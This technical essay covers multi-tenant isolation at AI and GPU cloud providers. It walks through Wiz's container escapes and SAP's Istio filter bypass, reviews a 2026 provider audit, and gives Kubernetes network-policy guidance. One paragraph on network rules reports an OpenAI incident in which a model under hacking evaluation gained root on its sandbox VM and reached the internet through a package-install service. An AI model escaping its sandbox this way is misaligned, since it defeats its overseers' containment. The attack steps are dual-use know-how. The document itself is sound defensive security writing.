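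The slides, by Ben-Sasson and Riancho, cover two cases. At Replicate, the researchers escaped to the node and found the password for a central database that held the queue of prediction requests. Access to the database could have exposed prompts and results from public and private models, and let an attacker interfere with them. Wiz had earlier reached a shared request queue at Replicate through its own pod's network connection. Either a stronger container or a password that opened only one tenant's part of the queue would have stopped the new route.

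The exposure was more serious at DigitalOcean's Paperspace, a service for running machine-learning work. The node held powerful credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 nodes. According to Ben-Sasson and Riancho, those credentials gave access to models, source code and customers' secrets. The secret shown on the slides seems to belong to the researchers' own test container, so they demonstrated the access without showing anyone else's data. Wiz worked with both providers and NVIDIA on fixes.

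*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson, 2025) adds Azure as a third case. One provider suffered only minor impact. At another, the researchers alerted the defenders by moving through the network, and at the third they took over the whole service. The summary does not say which provider had which outcome, but the slides suggest that the researchers took over DigitalOcean's service and moved between systems at Replicate, which leaves Azure with the minor impact. All three ran the same vulnerable toolkit, so the outcomes differed because of how each provider had built the rest of its platform.

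### The 2026 audit of GPU rental companies

Those tests took place before providers had a patch. SemiAnalysis later checked what providers had done with patches that were already public. For the third edition of the firm's ClusterMAX ratings, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026 and looked more briefly at many providers that rent out only single machines.

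Providers supplied the clusters. The testers compared the installed software with a list of minimum safe versions, looked for configuration mistakes visible to customers, and ran performance and reliability tests for up to several days. They used interviews to cover what these checks could not. Earlier editions had mostly checked versions, but this time the team also built working demonstrations of known flaws, with some help from AI models, and offered the audits for free.

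The testers told every provider what they had found and how to reproduce and repair it, and gave each one 90 days. All the repairs were made in that time, and either the provider confirmed them in writing or the testers verified them. When a provider was slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis also told the provider's customers and investors. The published article covers only flaws that were already public.

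The audit is good evidence that certain failures exist at working providers, but much weaker evidence of how common they are. Nanos and colleagues report escapes at "multiple providers" without saying how many, and they leave most of them unnamed. SemiAnalysis also has an interest in its ratings. But the providers chose which clusters to submit for rating, so the average customer may well get something worse.

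#### An old escape, and a virtual machine around it

The testers ran a container image that could detect whether a node was still vulnerable to CVE-2025-23266. Although NVIDIA had published the fix at least nine months earlier, the test escaped its container at several providers and gained root access to the host machine.

That machine was itself a virtual one, so the testers had not reached the physical host or any other tenant's virtual machine. Nanos and colleagues conclude that platforms that put every container inside a virtual machine are much safer than platforms that rely on containers alone. The tests partly support this conclusion, because the flaw exposed only one virtual machine instead of every container on a shared host. But the testers did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so the tests do not measure how strong that boundary was.

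Only a handful of the providers had an automated system for following security bulletins, and the others mostly patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. In a comparison with Azure, one low-rated provider failed all four version checks. Azure passed those four, but its NVIDIA driver was below the minimum version in the environments the team tested. Large providers evidently run outdated software too, so it is unwise to choose a boundary that holds only when everything is up to date.

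#### From one tenant to another

The most serious result came from a provider that used vCluster's open-source software to divide a Kubernetes cluster among customers. The testers first noticed that they could see information about other tenants, including the names of their Kubernetes namespaces and the labels on nodes. Tenants shared nodes, and the provider reassigned machines from one tenant to another without reinstalling them.

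Closer inspection turned up several faults that made each other worse:

- All the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including the GPU Operator that served everyone.
- The cluster did not correctly enforce default-deny network rules.
- The kubelet on every node, the agent that starts containers there, had an address that anyone on the internet could reach.

Together these gave the testers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in its environment. They built one of them in an afternoon. To avoid touching a customer's account, they had the provider set up a second account for them and ran code in it from their first. This proves that a tenant could go beyond reaching an internal service and run code in another tenant's environment.

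One of the other customers on the cluster was a well-known company that served open models to the public. An attacker on the cluster might have read its users' prompts or changed the answers. Changed answers can cause damage outside the cluster, because a coding agent with broad permissions may run any command in a model's response. Nanos and colleagues describe this as possible but do not report that anyone did it.

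The provider needed months of reminders to make the repair, which mostly just meant upgrading vCluster to a modern version and following its recommendations. SemiAnalysis also found failures in networks, network cards and monitoring dashboards, some of which could expose tenants that shared no node.

### Separate control planes and separate nodes

vCluster replied in September 2026 that the provider had deployed its software against its documentation. The provider used a mode called Shared Nodes. In that mode, each tenant gets its own Kubernetes control plane, with its own API server and settings, but all tenants' pods still run on the nodes of one underlying cluster. vCluster considers this acceptable inside a single company and "absolutely problematic" for a service that sells Kubernetes to outside customers. For those it recommends Private Nodes, which belong to one tenant.

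Nanos and colleagues agree with vCluster about the cause. Separating tenants' control planes is easy to confuse with separating their containers, because a tenant with its own control plane seems to have a whole cluster to itself. It can create namespaces, install extensions and choose its own Kubernetes version without affecting the neighbours. None of this protects the neighbours if an attacker escapes from a container onto a node where their containers also run. vCluster adds that tenants with private nodes still need separate networks.

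The reply is fair, but Private Nodes, the mode that vCluster recommends, became generally available only in August 2025. If the provider's copy of vCluster was as old as the rest of its software, it predated that mode, and the provider would have had to upgrade before following the advice.

The same design had already drawn criticism at CoreWeave, a large GPU rental company, which once gave each tenant a Kubernetes namespace on a shared cluster and also used vCluster with shared nodes. SemiAnalysis objected in March 2025 that an attacker could escape from a container and move on to a neighbour. According to vCluster, CoreWeave had seen the design's limits years earlier and built its own Kubernetes service, which took years and a large team. A provider that starts with shared nodes and changes later could face similar work.

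Private nodes would have fixed only some of the weaknesses in the 2026 case. An attacker who escaped a container would no longer have been on a machine shared with other tenants. But the kubelets would still have been reachable from the internet, so the provider also needed to fix the network.

### Virtual machines or dedicated hardware

Wiz and SemiAnalysis both reject containers as the only barrier between tenants. Wiz accepts virtual machines as a strong enough barrier, but SemiAnalysis would not rely on them alone.

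The evidence for virtual machines is decent. They contained the escapes in the SemiAnalysis tests, and tenants in separate virtual machines don't share a kernel. With passthrough, they don't share a GPU driver either. A provider can still put several tenants on an eight-GPU server, so virtual machines cost far less than bare metal for small customers.

Nanos and colleagues list breakouts from virtual machines among the results of their audit. However, they give details only of the container escapes, where they say they did not go on to attack the virtual machine. The entry may refer to something they chose not to publish, but it is weak evidence against relying on virtual machines. vCluster's point that every isolation layer has a history of published flaws is a better argument, because a provider that patches monthly may leave a hypervisor flaw open for weeks.

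Hedgehog, which sells software for separating tenants in the network, claims in *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* that virtual machines do not work for GPU clusters at all. It argues that good GPU performance requires turning off the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach. Without the IOMMU, a tenant could use its GPU to read or change the host's memory.

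Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* lists the IOMMU as a requirement, and the software won't start in passthrough mode when the IOMMU is off. NVIDIA's instructions for Kata and the Firecracker proposal require it too, so the objection isn't generally true. A provider could still misconfigure its machines for speed, so an auditor should check the setting on the hosts, but this risk isn't a reason to rule out virtual machines.

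Dedicated hardware also has weaknesses. A tenant with full control of a physical server may be able to alter software that survives an operating system reinstall, such as software on some network cards, and the altered software is then still there for the next tenant. A virtual machine with a well-chosen set of devices keeps tenants further from such components. Physical separation protects tenants from others who are using machines at the same time, but it protects them from a machine's previous tenants only if the provider cleans the machine properly between uses.

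Neither choice protects the services that tenants share elsewhere. Black Hat's *Lost in Normalization* (2026) summarizes an attack that began in a single isolated container on the GPU version of Azure Container Instances. A configuration mistake had exposed the image of an internal component, and the researchers found two flaws in its code. These flaws let them steal the credentials for other tenants' private image registries and then gain write access to a registry that the service itself used. Microsoft retired the service shortly after the disclosure. Because the attack went through components that served all tenants, stronger isolation of the researchers' container might not have stopped it.

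For a general-purpose platform, a sensible minimum is a virtual machine that never holds more than one tenant, with current patches on both the virtual machine and the host beneath it. This removes the most common failure at a price that small customers can afford. The hypervisor is still a single point of failure, but its failure exposes only the tenants on one server, provided that the host holds no credentials for the rest of the platform. Ben-Sasson and Riancho's results at DigitalOcean show how important that condition is.

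Separate physical machines make sense for customers who can fill them, or whose models are valuable enough to make attacking a hypervisor worthwhile. A buyer who pays for this should ask whether "dedicated" covers the whole server or just the GPU, who used the server before, and what the provider reinstalled between customers.

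## Separating customer code from provider processes in the same pod

Kata Containers runs each pod in its own virtual machine, which keeps a customer's code away from other tenants' pods. It doesn't protect the provider's own sidecar, because the sidecar runs inside the same virtual machine as the customer's container. Dedicated nodes don't protect it either. If the sidecar holds a password for something that all customers share, a customer who gets that password can use it without breaking out of the pod.

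### What a sidecar shares with the customer's container

Providers use sidecars because they can't rewrite their customers' code. Kubernetes' *Sidecar Containers* lists logging, monitoring and security among the functions a sidecar can add without altering the main application. With a sidecar, a customer can package a model without knowing how the platform's queue works, and the provider can replace the queue without asking every customer to rebuild an image. One common type, which Kubernetes (2025) calls an ambassador, makes network requests for the application, handling encryption and finding the right server.

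Replicate's director process does a similar job, but its design, which nickstenning and colleagues call "inversion of control", is also a security measure. Director handles all contact with the rest of the platform, so the customer's container needs no password for the queue.

How well this works depends on what the two containers share.

| Resource | Shared by default? | What customer code may gain |
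| --- | --- | --- |
| Network interfaces and address | Yes, always | Access to any port the sidecar opens for local use, and with extra privileges the sidecar's traffic |
| Storage volumes | No, only those attached to both | The files in them |
| Process namespace | No | A view of the sidecar's processes, and possibly its files and passwords |
| Numbering of users | Yes | The sidecar's identity, wherever a rule goes by user ID |

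Kubernetes can't give one container in a pod its own network. Because the containers share an address, a firewall outside the pod can't distinguish their traffic. If the firewall lets the sidecar connect to the queue, it also lets the customer's code attempt to connect, so only a credential can distinguish the two.

Containers in the same pod can't see each other's processes unless the pod's definition turns on process sharing. Kubernetes' *KEP-495*, the design proposal for the feature, set it to off by default. Sharing helps with debugging, but according to Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod*, it lets each container see the others' processes, including passwords passed to them as arguments or environment variables, and reach the others' files. The only remaining protection is ordinary Unix file permissions, which don't help much if both containers run as the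 same user.

Linux identifies users by number, and the containers in a pod normally share one set of numbers, so the kernel treats user 5000 in the customer's container and user 5000 in the sidecar as the same user. Newer versions of Kubernetes can give each pod a separate set, which protects the node, but the containers inside the pod still share it.

The separation also depends on the containers' privileges. Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, which an operator can grant or remove one at a time. NET_RAW lets a process build network packets by hand. According to *Drop CAP_NET_RAW*, a sample rule for Kyverno, which enforces admission policies, containers have this capability by default and can use it to forge packets. NET_ADMIN lets a process change network interfaces and traffic rules, and a container normally has it only if someone has added it.

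Istio, an open-source tool for managing traffic between services, often runs its proxy as a sidecar to the application. Istio's *Security Best Practices* describes only a "minimal security boundary" between the two. Its *Security Model* tells operators to assume that an attacker who controls the application also controls the sidecar, for instance through the proxy's administrative interface, and may steal the proxy's private keys.

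That assumption is right for deciding what to put in a sidecar, but the boundary can be slightly stronger than it implies. The best-practices guide bases it partly on containers sharing a process namespace, which they don't do by default in Kubernetes. At Replicate, the separation between processes held, but the network was the weak point.

### Replicate

Wiz started from its own container, where its code ran as root. The pod lacked the privileges that would have made it easy to escape to the node, and it had no Kubernetes service account, so the researchers could not use the cluster's API server. But they noticed an open network connection that belonged to a process they couldn't see. They concluded that their container shared a network namespace, but not a process namespace, with the container running that process, which was called director.

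The connection led to a server running Redis, a data store that Replicate used for its request queue. Director sent its traffic unencrypted, and the model container had both NET_RAW and NET_ADMIN, so the researchers could read the traffic. Replicate had presumably added NET_ADMIN, though neither company's account explains why.

Redis required a password, which the researchers couldn't find in their pod. But it checks the password only when a client connects, and director had already logged in. Because the connection wasn't encrypted, the server couldn't distinguish director's messages from forged ones sent over it. The researchers could therefore add commands to director's session, and the server executed them.

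The researchers diverted a request from their second account and also showed that they could change the model's output. Wiz inferred that an attacker could also have read any personal information in customers' prompts, altered those prompts and sent queries to private models. Wiz doesn't report querying anyone else's private model, but someone who can write to the queue can presumably request a prediction from any model that gets its requests from it.

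#### Two conditions

According to nickstenning and colleagues, the attack required the model to have raw access to the network namespace it shared with director, and director's traffic to be unencrypted. Without raw access, customer code can neither see director's packets nor forge them. If the traffic were encrypted, customer code would see only scrambled data, and the server would reject anything it inserted.

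Replicate already knew the traffic needed encryption, but its engineers thought they had time to add it because they believed network isolation kept model code away from that traffic. They had missed that the model and director shared a network namespace. Wiz says development teams are often unaware that containers in a pod share a network, and that it had seen the same pattern elsewhere.

Replicate thought its isolation worked and that it could add encryption later. Postponing encryption would have been reasonable if the isolation had worked, but nobody had confirmed that it did, and Replicate in fact had neither protection. Engineers who postpone one safeguard because they are relying on another should at least check the other one first.

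#### The repairs

Replicate first started encrypting its internal traffic. When its engineers consulted Wiz, the researchers advised them to remove raw network access from model containers if possible. Less than 24 hours later, on February 2, 2024, Replicate dropped NET_RAW and NET_ADMIN from all model containers. This was enough to stop the attack, just over two weeks after the initial report. Since February 20, Replicate has also encrypted all internal traffic from model pods with TLS.

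The privilege change took a day, so Replicate could probably have fixed the vulnerability about two weeks sooner by making that change first. Encryption was still worth adding because it protects the traffic if someone later restores a capability by mistake. Wiz praised Replicate's handling of the report.

Neither repair moved director out of the customer's network namespace or limited what director's credentials could access. The lack of limits on those credentials mattered later, when Wiz researchers escaped to a Replicate node by another route and found the password for a central database that held the queue.

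### SAP AI Core

The filter meant to keep customer code off SAP's internal network failed. SAP ran Istio's proxy as a sidecar in each customer's pod. Rules in the pod's network namespace sent outgoing connections to the proxy, which allowed or blocked them. At first, Wiz could reach very little.

This type of filter has to exempt the proxy, or the proxy's own outgoing connections would loop back to it. Istio's rules exempt the proxy by its user ID, which is the same in every standard installation. Any other process in the pod that runs under that ID is also exempt.

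SAP's admission policy should have prevented that. It rejected containers configured to run as root, and it blocked every other dangerous option the researchers tried except two. First, customers could run a container under any user ID other than root's, including the proxy's, and a container using the proxy's ID could contact the internal network without restriction. Second, customers could turn on process sharing with the sidecar, which exposed the proxy's configuration, including a token for Istio's central server. With the token, the researchers could read settings that described the internal environment.

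A provider that relies only on Restricted, the strictest profile in Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards*, would still accept both of the settings that Wiz used. The profile allows containers to run as any user ID except 0, which is root. It forbids pods from sharing the node's process namespace but has no rule against containers in the same pod sharing one with each other.

#### Behind the filter

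Once past the filter, the researchers found several services that asked for no login:

- A log store, Grafana Loki, returned its full configuration on request, including the AWS keys it used to reach its own storage. That storage held logs from SAP's services and from customers' pods.
- Six file shares on Amazon's Elastic File System let anyone on the network read and change their contents. They held code and training data in folders labelled by customer ID. Wiz says these shares are often left open because the default configuration requires no credentials.
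- The server part of an old version of Helm, the deployment tool, disclosed passwords for SAP's internal stores of container images and software packages. It also accepted instructions to install software. The researchers used it to start a pod with full administrative rights over the cluster.

The leak was already serious, but the third service made a takeover possible. An attacker could have used the rights it gave to enter other customers' pods, take or alter their models and data, and read the credentials they had stored for AI Core to fetch data from other clouds. The researchers found working keys for AWS, SAP's HANA database service and Docker Hub in plain text among their own account's secrets. They also found a key that could change SAP's images on Google's registry, and so possibly the software that other customers would run next.

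Wiz states that no customer data was compromised, and relays SAP's view that the logs from SAP's own services weren't sensitive. But TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) quotes one of the researchers, Hillai Ben-Sasson, as saying of the work at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts". Both statements can be true if "compromised" means that data reached a malicious party. Customers who want to know whether anybody opened their files should ask that specifically.

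#### A repair that did not hold

Wiz reported its findings on January 25, 2024, and SAP replied two days later. SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the affected secrets on February 16, but Wiz bypassed that fix on February 28 using two new flaws. SAP deployed fixes for all the reported flaws on May 15, 111 days after the first report, and Wiz published its account on July 17.

Wiz doesn't describe the first repair or say which two flaws defeated it. SAP may have closed one way past the filter and left the services behind it open to anyone who found another, but that is a guess. Either way, SAP could not know whether the repair had worked until someone attacked the system again.

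#### An old warning

SAP's filter relied on Istio's proxy as a security boundary for outbound traffic, which Istio's developers had long advised against. Their documentation for version 1.9, from 2021, warned that the proxy's outbound restrictions were "not a strong security boundary". In August 2023, about five months before Wiz's report, a security firm told Istio's maintainers about the user-ID exemption. According to Pulse Security's *istio egress bypass*, the maintainers replied the next day that this was expected and documented behaviour.

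*Best Practices for Secure Istio Deployment with Gloo Mesh Core*, published by Solo.io, attributes the incident to the assumption that a sidecar works as a firewall and to SAP's failure to stop customers from impersonating the proxy. Solo.io sells an Istio product and so has reason to defend Istio, but the documentation supports this explanation.

The mistake is understandable, though, because in Pulse Security's test an ordinary connection to an unapproved website failed, just as it would behind a real firewall. An engineer who tried only that would conclude that the filter worked. Even after the disclosure, SC Media described Istio's role at SAP as "a sort of firewall".

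### What would have stopped each attack

Both companies put a control within reach of the code it was meant to restrain. Director kept the queue's password from the model but authenticated with it over a network connection that the model could tamper with. SAP's filter ran in the customer's pod and trusted a user ID that the customer could choose.

The services behind these controls differed in how they restricted access, which, judging from the published accounts, affects which measures would have worked. Replicate's queue required a login, so Wiz needed a session that director had already opened. SAP's internal services mostly accepted anyone who could reach them, and Wiz thinks hardening them could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

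| Measure | Replicate | SAP AI Core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network rule enforced outside the pod | Little effect, since director needed the same connection | Would have blocked the log store, file shares and deployment tool |
| No NET_RAW or NET_ADMIN for customer code | Would have stopped the attack | No effect on this route |
| Fixed user ID for customer code | Would have helped if the code could not become root | Would have stopped customers from posing as the proxy |
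| Encryption with certificate checks | Would have stopped the attack | No effect while the services accepted any caller |
| Login at every internal service | Already in place at the queue | Would have prevented most of the damage |
| Credentials that open only one tenant's data | Would have protected other customers | Would have protected other customers' files, if the shares checked them |

None of the measures before the last row would clearly have stopped both attacks. A provider that had read only Replicate's disclosure might have dropped the network capabilities and encrypted its traffic, but still been vulnerable to the SAP attack.

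### Moving enforcement out of the pod

Istio recommends sending outbound traffic through a separate gateway and using Kubernetes network policies, which the network plugin enforces on the node, to block any other way out. A customer who bypasses the sidecar is then still subject to rules that the pod can't change. The sidecar can stay to measure traffic or catch accidental connections, but it isn't a complete filter, because Istio redirects only TCP traffic and lets other protocols past.

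The proxy can also run outside the customer's pod. In Istio's newer ambient mode, one proxy on each node serves all the pods there, so customer code can't alter it from inside a pod. The customer's pod also loses access to the token that a sidecar would use to request certificates. In a 2026 article on Istio's website, a team that chose this mode also cited fewer restarts and lower memory use than with a proxy in every pod.

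The drawback is that the node's proxy holds the private keys of every pod it serves. Istio limits the damage by letting the proxy request certificates only for pods on its own node. On a node with ten tenants, a flaw in the proxy could still expose all ten tenants' identities. If each node belongs to one tenant, a flaw could expose only that tenant's keys. The network rules are still necessary because Istio doesn't guarantee that outgoing traffic passes through the proxy in either mode.

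A provider's helper, such as director, can also run in a separate pod. It then has its own address, so a network rule can let the helper reach the queue while blocking the model. The model's container needs to accept requests only from the helper. This setup adds a network hop to each request, and the provider has to keep each helper paired with its model. The extra hop is negligible for a model that takes six seconds to answer, but if a model answers in a few milliseconds, a provider may prefer to keep the helper as a sidecar and restrict it carefully.

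Moving the helper isn't enough to make it safe, because it still reads data that customer code produces, such as a model's output. A bug in how it handles that data could let a customer take it over.

### Privileges and user identities

Customer code that computes predictions does not normally need NET_RAW or NET_ADMIN. The simplest rule is to remove every capability and add back only those the workload demonstrably needs. The Restricted profile in Kubernetes' standards requires containers to drop all capabilities and allows them to add back only the one for opening low-numbered network ports.

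The middle profile, Baseline, forbids a pod from adding NET_RAW, but a container that adds no capabilities keeps the runtime's defaults, which often include NET_RAW. At Replicate, Baseline would have disallowed NET_ADMIN if the pod's definition had requested it, but it would not have removed NET_RAW if the runtime granted it by default.

Auditors may already have this item on a checklist. Tenable's *5.2.7 Minimize the admission of containers with the NET_RAW capability* reproduces a benchmark item for OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. The item calls for at least one policy that rejects containers with the capability. Several of OpenShift's standard policies, including restricted-v2, drop all capabilities. Auditors still have to check which policy applies to customers' pods, because a strict policy that applies only to the provider's own services doesn't restrict customer containers.

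Istio can conflict with the Restricted profile. Unless the operator installs a separate plugin on each node, every pod with an Istio sidecar starts with a short-lived container that sets up the traffic rules and needs both network capabilities, NET_ADMIN and NET_RAW. Kubernetes rejects a whole pod if any container in it breaks the profile, so it would reject these pods. An engineer in a hurry might relax the profile for customers' pods altogether. The Istio project generally recommends the plugin, which keeps the privileges in one place on the node.

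The provider should set the customer container's user ID in the pod's definition. Otherwise, the container uses the setting in its image, which the customer wrote. The ID should differ from the sidecar's, and no rule should give customer code special treatment because of its ID.

Setting the user ID when a container starts isn't enough if the code inside can change it later. As Pulse Security described in 2023, a process running as root can normally switch to any user ID. Customer containers should therefore not run as root, and the provider should turn on the setting that prevents a process from gaining privileges after it starts. Many images expect to run as root, so some will stop working. A provider that has to support them should assume the customer controls the user ID and use another way to separate customer code from its own processes.

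A broader weakness of SAP's policy was that it listed what to forbid. Wiz tried one option after another until it found two that weren't on the list, and Kubernetes adds new options in almost every release. It is safer to let customers fill in a short form with fields such as the image, the command and the number of GPUs, and have the provider's software write the rest of the definition. Customers then can't use the form to set an option it doesn't offer, such as process sharing, even if nobody thought to ban that option. The admission policy can still check the result in case a customer gets around the form.

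This is harder for a service whose selling point is that customers can submit detailed job definitions, as they could at SAP. Such a service can accept the customer's file and copy only approved fields from it, but it will then reject some legitimate jobs.

### Authenticating every internal call

Encryption hides traffic and protects it from tampering, but by itself it doesn't control who may use a service. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates, so a service can identify the program calling it. Istio sets up mutual TLS automatically where it can, but by default the receiving proxy also accepts plain, unauthenticated connections so that companies can adopt mutual TLS gradually. Customer code that bypasses its own sidecar could connect this way. Istio recommends switching to strict mode, which refuses such connections.

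Strict mode still admits any client with a valid certificate, and a customer's pod may well have one. Each service therefore needs a list of allowed callers and should refuse all others. A log store, for example, might accept entries from the log collector, searches from the dashboard, and nothing from customers' pods. This check belongs on the receiving side because Istio guarantees that a client can't bypass another pod's sidecar.

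The caller has to check certificates too. If director accepted any certificate, customer code that redirected director's traffic could pose as the queue. Similarly, the Istio 1.9 documentation warned that a proxy that encrypts outgoing traffic doesn't verify the server unless the operator has named the certificate authorities it should trust.

Some services are not covered by any such system. Amazon's file shares have their own access rules, which the provider must turn on separately. There was no good reason to run the old Helm server, since Helm's developers had removed it from the next major version in 2019.

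Finally, the service should limit each credential to one tenant. On Larch, the invented platform, per-tenant credentials would replace the shared queue password. A customer who took over a sidecar would then get only requests already on their way to that customer's own model.

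## Writing network rules for internal and outbound traffic

Requiring a login at each internal service limits what customer code can do after it connects. A network rule can block the connection itself, which also protects any service mistakenly left without a login. A rule's effectiveness depends largely on where the provider enforces it.

### Where to enforce a rule

Traffic from a customer's container leaves the pod and passes through the node's kernel and network card. It then crosses a physical switch or, in a public cloud, a virtual network that the cloud company runs in software. A provider can filter the traffic at any of these points.

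A filter inside the pod is the weakest choice, as Wiz showed at SAP. The node's kernel, outside the pod, normally enforces Kubernetes network rules. An attacker with root in an ordinary container would have to escape to the node before they could change those rules.

Rules in the cloud's virtual network still apply after an escape, because the cloud company enforces them outside the virtual machine that serves as the node. An incident that OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July gives some evidence of this. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment without direct internet access. According to its later technical report, one model gained root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. Presumably at least some of those controls were outside that machine. The model then reached the internet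 through a service for installing software packages.

Cloud-level rules have two weak points. If the node holds credentials that can edit the rules, an attacker on the node can edit them too. The rules also often apply to a node's whole network connection, so they can't separate tenants who share the node.

Some network cards, such as NVIDIA's BlueField, contain a small computer that can apply each tenant's firewall rules. Nanos and colleagues explain that the default mode on BlueField cards trusts the host's administrator and gives the host a private link to the card's processor. A tenant who rents a whole machine is usually its administrator, and can therefore reach the rules meant to contain them. NVIDIA also offers a zero-trust mode that closes the link. Nanos and colleagues found at least one host with the link open after checking only a handful of providers.

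A rule in the switch still applies even if an attacker controls the whole host. Hedgehog, a vendor, estimates that a serious incident exposes about 72% of a cluster with a flat network, but only about 4% of one whose switches separate the tenants. These figures come from the company's own model, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. However, a switch can't filter traffic between two pods on the same node, because that traffic never reaches the switch.

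| Where the rule runs | If an attacker controls the container | If an attacker controls the node | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the pod | May fail | Fails | Runs beside customer code |
| In the node's kernel | Holds | Fails | Shares the kernel with every pod on the node |
| In the cloud's virtual network | Holds | Holds, unless the node has credentials to change it | Often can't separate pods on one node |
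| On the network card | Holds | Holds only if the host can't manage the card | Default settings may trust the host |
| In the switch | Holds | Holds | No effect on traffic within a node |

Detailed rules on the node combine well with coarser rules enforced outside it. The node's rules can distinguish one pod from another, and the outer rules still apply if the node is compromised. OpenAI's plan after the incident requires two such independent layers for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster.

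### How Kubernetes network policies work

Kubernetes' built-in format for these rules is NetworkPolicy. Each policy selects pods in one namespace by their labels and lists the connections they may receive (ingress) or make (egress), by pod, namespace, address range and port. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes how these policies work. They differ from an ordinary firewall in ways that matter to an auditor.

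By default, a pod can make and receive any connection. Once a policy selects the pod for ingress or egress, its traffic in that direction is limited to what its policies allow. The two directions are independent, so a pod with strict ingress rules may still be able to contact anything.

Policies only add permissions, so a pod selected by several policies gets everything that any of them allows, whatever their order. A single stray policy that allows all traffic therefore undoes a default deny. A connection between two pods must be allowed by both the sender's egress rules and the receiver's ingress rules. Replies on an allowed connection pass automatically.

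To create a default deny, the provider writes a policy that selects every pod in the namespace and allows nothing. The policy should name both ingress and egress. If it names neither, Kubernetes applies it to ingress, and to egress only if the policy contains egress rules. A policy that allows nothing has no egress rules, so it would leave outbound traffic open.

A single hyphen can also change a rule's meaning. A policy that should admit only the gateway pods in the provider's namespace needs a namespace selector and a pod selector in the same list entry, so that both conditions apply. A hyphen before the second selector splits them into two entries, and the policy then admits every pod in the provider's namespace plus any pod labelled as a gateway in the tenant's own namespace. Kubernetes recommends using its `describe` command to check how it has interpreted a policy.

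As noted earlier, none of this has any effect unless the network plugin enforces it. Even with a suitable plugin, some traffic is exempt or unpredictable:

- Traffic inside a pod. Containers in the same pod can always connect to each other over the local address, so a policy can't protect a sidecar from the customer's container.
- Traffic between a pod and its own node. Kubernetes always allows it, so customer code can contact the kubelet or any other program listening on that node. Those programs need a login, a firewall on the node, or both.
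- Pods on the host network. These use the node's address instead of their own, and most plugins treat their traffic as the node's and ignore their labels. The provider's admission policy should refuse this option to customers.
- Protocols other than TCP, UDP and SCTP. A policy that denies everything may still let a ping through, depending on the plugin.

A pod that starts before the network plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected at first, and the Kubernetes API doesn't show when the plugin has finished. It is safer to create the policies along with the tenant's namespace, check them with a test pod and only then admit customer code. Whether open connections survive a policy change depends on the plugin. After an emergency change, the provider should restart the affected pods, since an attacker's existing connection may otherwise stay open.

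### Rules that tenants cannot override

NetworkPolicy was designed for application owners to protect their own applications. Any customer, engineer or installation tool with permission to create policies in a namespace can therefore allow more traffic there. A hosting platform needs some rules that nobody working inside a namespace can undo.

A newer format, ClusterNetworkPolicy, lets the cluster's administrator write rules for many namespaces at once and deny traffic explicitly. According to Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies*, rules in the Admin tier are evaluated first, then ordinary NetworkPolicies, then a Baseline tier of defaults that a namespace's own policies can override. Within the Admin and Baseline tiers, the first matching rule applies. Accept allows the connection and Deny blocks it, both without checking later tiers, while Pass sends it to the next tier for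 evaluation. Google's platform allows traffic that matches nothing in any tier.

AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network policy capabilities* gives the example of an Admin rule that blocks internet access even after a developer writes a policy to allow it. Kubernetes' *Admin Network Policy (ANP)* mentions that an administrator might block metadata servers and internal cloud interfaces this way.

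The format is still new. Kubernetes' *API update for v1alpha2* (2025) says it replaces two earlier experimental formats, AdminNetworkPolicy and BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy, so instructions that use those names are out of date. *Network Policy API v0.2.0 released* (Seetharaman, 2026) announced it in June as an alpha version, with a beta planned for around the KubeCon North America conference. The plugins Calico and Kube-OVN already supported it then, and Isovalent says that Cilium, another widely used plugin, now follows it too. SecurityBrief UK reported on Google's preview in August. Amazon uses the same name for a version with its own API identifier, so a provider can't copy a file from one cloud to another without changing it.

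### A worked rule set

Suppose Larch, the invented platform, has replaced its sidecars with a request gateway in a separate pod, and its file share with a model store that pods reach over the network. An inference pod now needs to look up the store's name, fetch its weights from the store and take requests from the gateway. The gateway opens the connection to the pod and receives the answer over the same connection, so the pod never needs to open a connection to the gateway.

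Each tenant's namespace gets these rules as ordinary NetworkPolicies:

1. Close every pod in both directions, except as follows.
2. Inbound: allow gateway pods in the `requests` namespace to connect on TCP port 8080.
3. Outbound: allow connections to resolver pods in the `tenant-dns` namespace on UDP and TCP port 53.
4. Outbound: allow connections to store pods in the `model-store` namespace on TCP port 443.

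The Admin tier then applies the following to all tenant namespaces, in this order:

1. Pass the three permitted kinds of connection down to the namespace's own policies.
2. Deny connections from all other pods.
3. Deny connections to all other pods.
4. Deny connections to all addresses outside the cluster, for both IPv4 and IPv6.

The Admin tier deliberately overlaps with the tenant's own policies, so it still limits the model to the resolver and the store if somebody deletes those policies or adds one that allows everything. The last two rules are separate because a rule about namespaces covers only pods in the cluster. If a provider copied only Google's example for isolating a sensitive namespace, which is about traffic inside the cluster, the model could still reach the internet.

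Both sets of rules run in the node's kernel, so Larch also uses the cloud's virtual network to block outbound traffic from tenant nodes, except to the few destinations the nodes themselves need. The store and the resolver have their own ingress rules, and customers can't create pods in the provider's namespaces.

| Connection | Expected verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway to model, TCP 8080 | Allowed | Inbound rule |
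| Model to gateway, new connection | Blocked | The model only needs to reply |
| Model to tenant resolver, port 53 | Allowed | Outbound rule, though the resolver answers only for approved names |
| Model to any other resolver | Blocked | Not on the list |
| Model to model store, TCP 443 | Allowed | Outbound rule, and the store still checks the tenant's credential |
| Model to model store, any other port | Blocked | The rule covers one port |
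| Model to another tenant's pod | Blocked | Not on the list |
| Model to request queue, log store or image registry | Blocked | Not on the list |
| Model to Kubernetes API server | Blocked | Not on the list. Test both its internal service address and its real one |
| Model to metadata address | Blocked | Not on the list |
| Model to a public website, by name or by number | Blocked | Outside addresses denied |
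| Model to kubelet on another node | Blocked | Not on the list |
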